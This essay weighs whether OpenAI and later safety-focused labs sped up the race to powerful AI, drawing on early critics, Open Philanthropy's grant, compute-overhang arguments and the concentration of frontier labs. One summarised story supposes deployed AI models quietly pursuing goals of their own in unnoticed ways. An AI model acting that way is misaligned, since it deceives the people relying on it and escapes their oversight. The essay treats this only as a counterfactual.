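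The assurance available so far is weak. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have given evaluators useful access, but less than an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI proposed that labs publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Pachocki admits that labs calculate it differently, which makes comparisons hard. It would also probably miss much of what a model learns after pretraining.

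Amodei now doubts that voluntary promises will be enough. He wants Congress to require testing by agencies or licensed auditors who could block a dangerous release. OpenAI has not said what part governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, but it has asked members of Congress whether competition law would allow a joint slowdown.

### Did these labs make a slowdown possible, or necessary?

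On the favourable reading, the safety labs brought to the head of the industry people who were ready to ask for restraint when the danger became concrete. Anthropic made the first promise on evaluators, and its main rival matched it the same day. Sutskever had predicted in 2025 that fierce competitors would begin to work together on safety as AI became visibly powerful. The managers who ran Google's "Green Lane" in 2023 would probably not have published plans to limit their own research. Still, Hassabis also supported slowing down, and he had wanted a careful, cooperative route to AGI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

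The unfavourable reading is that the labs are asking governments to relieve a pressure they did much to create. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Alberto thinks those two companies now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch them. If he is right, the two leaders in the race were both founded for the sake of safety, and they can't easily blame the speed of the race on a careless third company.

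Labs also have financial reasons to ask for a slower race. Reed Albergotti, an editor at *Semafor*, argues that each new model costs so much more than the last that slowing down would make it easier for investors to see how the labs will turn a profit. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat several states' proposals for compulsory outside audits. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the labs are capturing their regulators, because companies usually do that slowly and out of sight, and they have less influence when the public is watching closely.

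Amodei's best defence is that a pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless, because researchers could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI did little harm by speeding up the race before 2024, and any delay they might create now would be far more useful. This is plausible for technical research, but much less so for the July letter's other requests. Governments could have spent those years working out how to inspect labs, verify a pause and negotiate with China, none of which required experiments on a powerful model.

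So far, the evidence that later safety-focused labs sped up the race is stronger than the evidence that they slowed it down. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 delayed the rush among the large companies by a few months at most, and its delay in 2026 offsets only a small part of a doubling in its own speed. The leaders' willingness to accept limits could still matter more than either, but only if governments impose limits that also bind the companies that never asked for them.

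## Would the same things have happened without OpenAI?

Most people who take a side on this question believe either that a race to build powerful AI was coming anyway and OpenAI only changed when it started, or that OpenAI set off a race that might not have started for years.

The argument that the race was coming anyway goes as follows.

1. Computing power was getting cheaper every year, whoever bought it.
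2. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had AI research labs before OpenAI existed, and Google's researchers invented the transformer.
3. Companies and governments in China and elsewhere had their own reasons to compete.
4. Someone else would therefore have built systems like GPT-3 and ChatGPT within a few years, and others would have chased them.

The argument that OpenAI set the race off goes as follows.

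1. DeepMind led the field, and it belonged to a single company that could afford to take its time.
2. Google was slow to release what its researchers built.
3. One release, ChatGPT, ended Google's restraint and then everyone else's.
4. Without OpenAI, the field would therefore have moved more slowly for long enough to matter.

The two conclusions are compatible. If OpenAI brought the race forward by two years, the race would have happened anyway, but the world still had two fewer years to prepare. The disagreement is about how much later the race would have started without OpenAI and how valuable the extra time would have been.

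Cheap computing shows that others could have built such models, but not that they would have. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an online reply to Christiano and others who say that rivals would soon have done the same work, objects that markets come close to efficiency only when people with the relevant knowledge compete hard. In 2019 hardly anyone was competing to build the largest language model, so a good idea could go unused for some time. By 2023 every large technology company wanted a chatbot. The claim that rivals would soon have done the same work is therefore much more convincing for chatbots after 2022 than for GPT-3.

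On the other side, the best-supported premise is that Google was slow, since its leaders refused for nearly three years to release a chatbot. The premise that DeepMind had a comfortable lead is weaker, and OpenAI's earliest critics disagreed about it.

### Two early critics

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which one of Musk's correspondents later sent him. Alexander objected mainly that careless people could use whatever OpenAI shared. He thought a careful team would lose any fair race, because it is quicker to build an AI without testing it. He had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and all join the careful side, and he feared that publishing would cancel the advantage this would give them.

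Alexander then asked what danger could justify this risk. If AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, a monopoly on it is a familiar problem, and governments have threatened to break up monopolies before. If AI improves so fast that its owner could defeat an army before anyone noticed, giving it to everyone also gives it to the worst people. He thought even a world run by Larry Page would be far less bad than extinction.

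Alexander had reasons to expect a sudden jump. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He inferred that once a machine was as clever as a cow, most of the remaining work might be adding more simulated neurons. He was partly right, because adding parameters improved language models enormously. But the improvement took years, and several companies were close together at most stages. This was closer to the gradual case, in which he accepted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense.

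OpenAI came to agree with him about sharing anyway. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, an online discussion of Altman's February 2023 plan, quotes Altman as writing that the company had been wrong to think it should release everything. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a split among safety researchers about sharing, and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

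At the end of his essay, Alexander writes that he had talked to people in the field, and his impression was that competition was already heating up, with careless teams moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI looked to him like a desperate attempt to get ahead of them. But in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI had wanted to let DeepMind go slowly and get everything right, and that Musk "murdered that plan" by founding OpenAI.

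The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If several teams were already rushing in 2015, DeepMind could not have gone slowly for long. Alexander wrote the 2015 account closer to the events, although it relies on conversations with people he did not name. He wrote the later one in the months after ChatGPT, when OpenAI's part in the race was most obvious.

Ben Hoffman, another blogger, made the fuller case against OpenAI in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He argued that if research at OpenAI and DeepMind was leading towards superintelligence, competition between them made it more dangerous. DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work when it got close to something dangerous, but with a credible competitor it could no longer count on having that time. Each lab would trust itself more than the other, see the other hurrying, and skip checks to get there first. By publishing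 its results, OpenAI would also create more competitors, some of them with no interest in safety.

Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab's research would lead to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI did harm by attracting money, talent and attention that would otherwise have gone to groups working directly on the long-term problem. He said he had talked to many people who worried about AI risk, and none was willing to claim, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

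One reader replied that Hoffman was wrong to see the field as a contest between two labs. The research groups at Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all older than OpenAI, and DeepMind was clearly first only in reinforcement learning. Hoffman admitted that he might have overrated DeepMind. Another reader, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was brewing but thought AlphaGo had done far more to cause it. Go is thousands of years old and matters much more in East Asia than chess does in the West. Schreiber expected governments there to respond, and noted that two Chinese teams took the top places in a leading image recognition contest in 2016.

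These replies weaken Hoffman's claim about DeepMind's lead more than his account of how a rival changes behaviour. Something like that account happened in 2023, when Google responded to OpenAI by making it easier for products to pass its safety reviews. His preferred guess has held up less well, since OpenAI's language models turned out to be the systems that many safety researchers now worry about. Schreiber's point is a problem for anyone who blames OpenAI alone, because AlphaGo came from DeepMind and would have alarmed Asian governments even without OpenAI.

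### Open Philanthropy's bet

One group worried about AI, the large American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose to work with OpenAI and gave it $30 million over three years. In exchange, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with this larger proposal.

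Open Philanthropy argued that a few organisations at the front of the field would matter enormously if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and that only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Close involvement with one of them would let Open Philanthropy encourage safety research, give that research more standing, and learn enough to respond to events. It did not argue that the world needed a counterweight to Google. It had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, and it listed Alexander's essay among its sources.

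This reasoning treats OpenAI's existence as given, so someone who thought the lab should never have been founded could still have supported the grant. Open Philanthropy also correctly predicted that OpenAI would be important. But the two organizations had close ties from the start. Open Philanthropy disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

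Hoffman replied in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI did not need the money and was really getting an endorsement from people known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His point about endorsement is fair, but the money was not trivial. OpenAI spent about $11 million in its first year, so the grant's $10 million a year would nearly have paid for another such year.

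It is unclear what Open Philanthropy's board seat changed. A contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalls that Altman welcomed Open Philanthropy but did not need it, and says it is a mistake to think the grant created OpenAI. The contributor adds that Karnofsky pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what any one director changed.

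### Musk, Mallaby and the charge of inevitability

Musk now says that OpenAI sped up AI. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with *The Economist*, he said he created OpenAI as a counterweight because Google had "more or less a monopoly on AI". Anthropic then came out of OpenAI and, in his view, took the lead. He said this had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention".

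Founders rarely say this about their own projects, which gives it some weight. But Musk had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI two months earlier, and he competes with both companies. He also said in the same answer that all roads seemed to lead to faster AI, so he might as well join in. This weakens his confession, because founding OpenAI made little difference if AI would have sped up just as much without it. If OpenAI did speed things up, he could have chosen a slower path in 2015.

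Mallaby, who has written the fullest history of DeepMind, leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. One argument in his book is that the rivalry between the United States and China made it almost impossible to restrain the rivalry among American companies. It is unclear whether this is his own view or Hassabis's. A reviewer of the book was unconvinced, pointing out that much of Mallaby's own evidence shows Musk and Altman starting a race for reasons unrelated to China. The reviewer added that countries more hostile to each other than America and China are today have signed treaties on nuclear weapons.

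The founders' emails from 2015 are about Google, so China can't explain why they founded OpenAI. It might still explain why a race would have come later without them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the main nuclear treaties only after each had built thousands of warheads. The treaties show that rivals can limit a race, which is a reason for hope now, but not that they could have avoided one.

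### Would a later start have meant a faster finish?

OpenAI's defenders also argue that, even if it sped up AI, starting early makes a sudden jump in abilities less likely. Chips keep improving, so if nobody tries to build a large model for several years, the first serious attempt can use much more computation than an earlier one could have, and abilities jump. This unused potential is called an overhang. A lab that starts early uses up the available computing power, so each further step has to wait for better chips or bigger budgets.

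Altman argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that AGI would be safest if it came soon and then improved slowly. He expected an early start to help because there would be "less of a compute overhang". He also argued that releasing weaker systems along the way gives people and institutions time to adapt.

Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) attaches numbers to the idea. Suppose that speeding AI up by one day now slows it by c days later, and that a day later is worth v times as much as a day now, because researchers will have stronger systems to study and politicians will take the danger more seriously. In units of present days, the speed-up is then worth

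c × v − 1.

Christiano guessed that c was about 0.5 for work on agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in steps. He put v at about 2, which gives 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, neither good nor bad. He thought any c between 0 and 0.9 was defensible, which gives results from −1 to +0.8. He was not writing about OpenAI's founding, but he thought more investment in the past would have slowed progress in 2023 and probably been good on balance. As an extreme case, he imagined people training GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million on many worse computers. Nobody could have scaled up much further after that, so progress would have been harder to make and easier for governments to regulate.

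A rough value of c for OpenAI follows from the fivefold yearly growth in training computation and the assumed 40% yearly fall in its cost. A field that started a year late could then buy 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as much computation with the same money. At fivefold growth, it takes

ln 1.67 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.32 years

to gain that much, so a late field would recover about a third of the lost time. Of the 15 months by which OpenAI may have brought GPT-3 forward, it would get back about five. By this estimate, OpenAI's speed-up did no net harm only if time near the arrival of powerful AI is worth at least three times as much as time in 2020. That is quite possible, though the calculation leaves out the chance that a late field would also spend more money at once.

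OpenAI can take only limited credit from this, by Christiano's reasoning. He noted that c must average zero over all kinds of progress, because if everything happens a day earlier, the end comes a day earlier too. Work on neglected methods uses up easy gains that others would have found later, so c is positive. Producing more and better chips has the opposite effect, because it raises the limit on everything that follows. OpenAI's bet on scaling in 2020 was closer to work on neglected methods, but the company later helped drive up demand for chips.

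Critics also doubt that Altman's behaviour fits his argument. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts his worry about an overhang, a large stock of unused computing power, with his plans to expand chip production. Someone with that worry would not normally want to build more computing power as quickly as possible. In a later comment on the piece, the same critic added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

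### The objection from other technologies

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a study by AI Impacts, found no good historical example. It drew mainly on a database of 135 technologies and 21 detailed case studies, several hundred graphs in all. An overhang would appear as steady progress, a pause imposed from outside, and then a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the earlier trend.

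AI Impacts suggested several reasons such cases are rare. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or leave some rules behind. Investors and talented people gradually leave while a ban lasts. Suppliers of the essential input also lose a customer, so the input improves more slowly.

These reasons apply better to a legal pause than to a world without OpenAI, in which researchers at Google and Facebook would have carried on. The point about suppliers also depends on the date. Until early 2022 Nvidia earned more from gaming than from data centres, so its chips would have improved without a boom in language models. Since then AI companies have become its main customers, and a slower race would have meant fewer chips. A delay in 2020 would therefore have left a larger overhang than an equal delay in 2024.

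How quickly AI progress would catch up after a delay is still a guess. *Cruxes for overhang* considers two possibilities, that a delayed lab catches up with the underlying curve or that it resumes at its old rate, and expects the truth to lie in between. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* holds that the delay is the main effect and any rebound is secondary, so anyone who thinks the rebound outweighs the delay has to show it. One reader replied that if each of three new generations of Nvidia chips were four times better, a billion dollars would buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause. But the fourfold gain came from one comparison of two chips running models, and three such gains in a row would be exceptional.

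Alexander cautioned in 2023 that the argument works only if companies that hurry now become careful later and governments respond sensibly when something goes wrong. Safety researchers also told him they already had enough work with existing systems. The pauses of 2026 suggest that some leading companies do become more careful, though they took many of those steps only after their own systems had caused incidents.

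### A history with nobody worried

One online author has imagined a world in which nobody took AGI seriously. In this story, Eliezer Yudkowsky never persuades anyone, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Language models appear quietly inside cloud services as tools for help desks and purchasing departments. Nobody spends much on training them with human feedback, because customers can add a blacklist. The field discovers scaling years late, when chips are plentiful, so companies go from small models to extremely powerful ones in a short time. By 2027 they have connected these models to logistics, finance and hospitals, and hardly anyone has asked whether the models might be pursuing goals of their own.

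The author says that none of this is evidence. The story is useful because it challenges the assumption that a world without safety-minded labs would have had more time and used it well. Extra years would help very little if nobody worried about safety.

But the story removes far more than OpenAI. Bostrom's book, DeepMind's safety work and the Future of Life Institute would all have existed without OpenAI, so a real history without the lab would have been far less complacent. The story also makes chips plentiful through a lucky event: during the pandemic, the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, licenses its technology to chip companies such as Intel, Nvidia and TSMC. Without this fictional licensing, a late boom would have run into a chip shortage, much as the real one did, and the jump would have been smaller.

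### Did AGI stay out of one company's hands?

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to be at the front, a more specific aim than speed or safety. By that test, the lab has succeeded so far. In July 2026, Musk named Anthropic as the leader. Amodei says the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and Chinese models are rarely more than a year behind. *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that China produces the best models with published weights, which anyone with enough computers can run without the developer's permission.

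OpenAI also deserves a good part of the credit for the number of leading American AI labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI to compete with it. Without these three companies, Google would probably have led American AI alone, with Meta and Microsoft some distance behind. Google had the researchers, chips and money, and its rivals learned to build large models partly from OpenAI's papers.

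Defenders who excuse OpenAI because the race was coming anyway have to accept that it was hardly needed as a counterweight, since other companies would have challenged Google. Critics who blame OpenAI for ending DeepMind's comfortable lead have to accept that Google would otherwise have been alone in front for longer, which is what OpenAI's founders feared. The critics' position is still consistent if Google's lead would have been safer than a race, as Alexander thought in 2015 and Hoffman's argument implies. Defenders can also be consistent if they claim that others would have challenged Google only after several years, and that a monopoly in those years was the greater danger.

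OpenAI's founders had hoped for more than a second company. Their launch announcement promised AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and AI concentrated in a handful of very rich firms falls far short of that. These firms are also financially tied to each other, since Google has invested in Anthropic and Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them.

There is also no agreed measure of how concentrated the frontier is. Counting companies makes it look fairly open, but doesn't measure how much power a small lead gives. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as it was a year before, as METR estimated, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a six-month lead did then. If AI speeds up AI research much further, one lab could pull away from several close competitors within months, and the existence of those competitors in 2026 would not have prevented a monopoly.

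### What each side needs at each step

The dispute is easier to judge one effect at a time, because someone can be right about one effect of OpenAI and wrong about another. The table lists what a person would have to believe about each effect to defend or blame the lab.

| Effect | To defend OpenAI | To blame OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Its researchers would have done much the same work at Google or Facebook | They would have worked on other things, or never worked together |
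| Scaling | Another lab would have built a model like GPT-3 within about a year | Sceptical managers elsewhere would have held out for several years |
| Release | Google or a start-up was about to launch a popular chatbot | Google would have kept refusing, and nobody else's product would have forced it to act |
| Investment | Companies would have spent as much once the models were useful | The money followed ChatGPT and would otherwise have come much later |
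| Talk of risk | The public alarm depended on OpenAI's products or people | Powerful systems would have alarmed people whoever built them |
| Safety rules | Other labs would not have adopted such rules without OpenAI and its former staff | Governments and outside researchers would have asked for the same rules |

In the last two rows, the two sides switch positions on whether OpenAI made a difference. Defenders who say that OpenAI changed nothing about the race often say that it alerted the public to the risks of AI, while critics tend to say that it sped up the race but that the public would have become alarmed anyway. Each side needs to explain why one effect depended on OpenAI and the other did not. Critics have a reasonable explanation, since alarm may depend on how capable the systems are, while haste depends on how close the competitors are. Defenders can say that there were many competitors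 but few lab leaders willing to talk about extinction. That was truer in 2015 than in 2023, when Hinton and the heads of rival labs were saying similar things.

Scaling is the hardest case for OpenAI's defenders. They have to argue that without OpenAI, other labs would have pursued scaling within a year, even though those labs had the means to try it and mostly hadn't. Release is the hardest case for critics, because in 2022 Google and several start-ups had working chatbots, and some of the start-ups had already launched theirs. Critics can answer that Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to launch a chatbot, would not have existed without OpenAI, but that argument doesn't apply to Google or Character.AI.

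Companies invested in language models because the models worked and customers wanted them. When they would have invested without OpenAI therefore depends on when the models would have been scaled up and released, and neither side can settle the first question without the second. The researchers who left Google for OpenAI could have sped up Google's work if they had stayed, which supports the defence. But a critic can reply that at Google they would have needed permission to spend millions of dollars on a single language model, and Google's managers were slow to give it.

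Whether similar safety rules would exist without OpenAI depends most on which people would still have worked in the field, because METR and Anthropic both grew out of the work of former OpenAI researchers. Christiano and Amodei might well have done similar work elsewhere, since both cared about AI safety before they joined OpenAI. But they would have had less experience running a leading lab, and perhaps less need for the rules.
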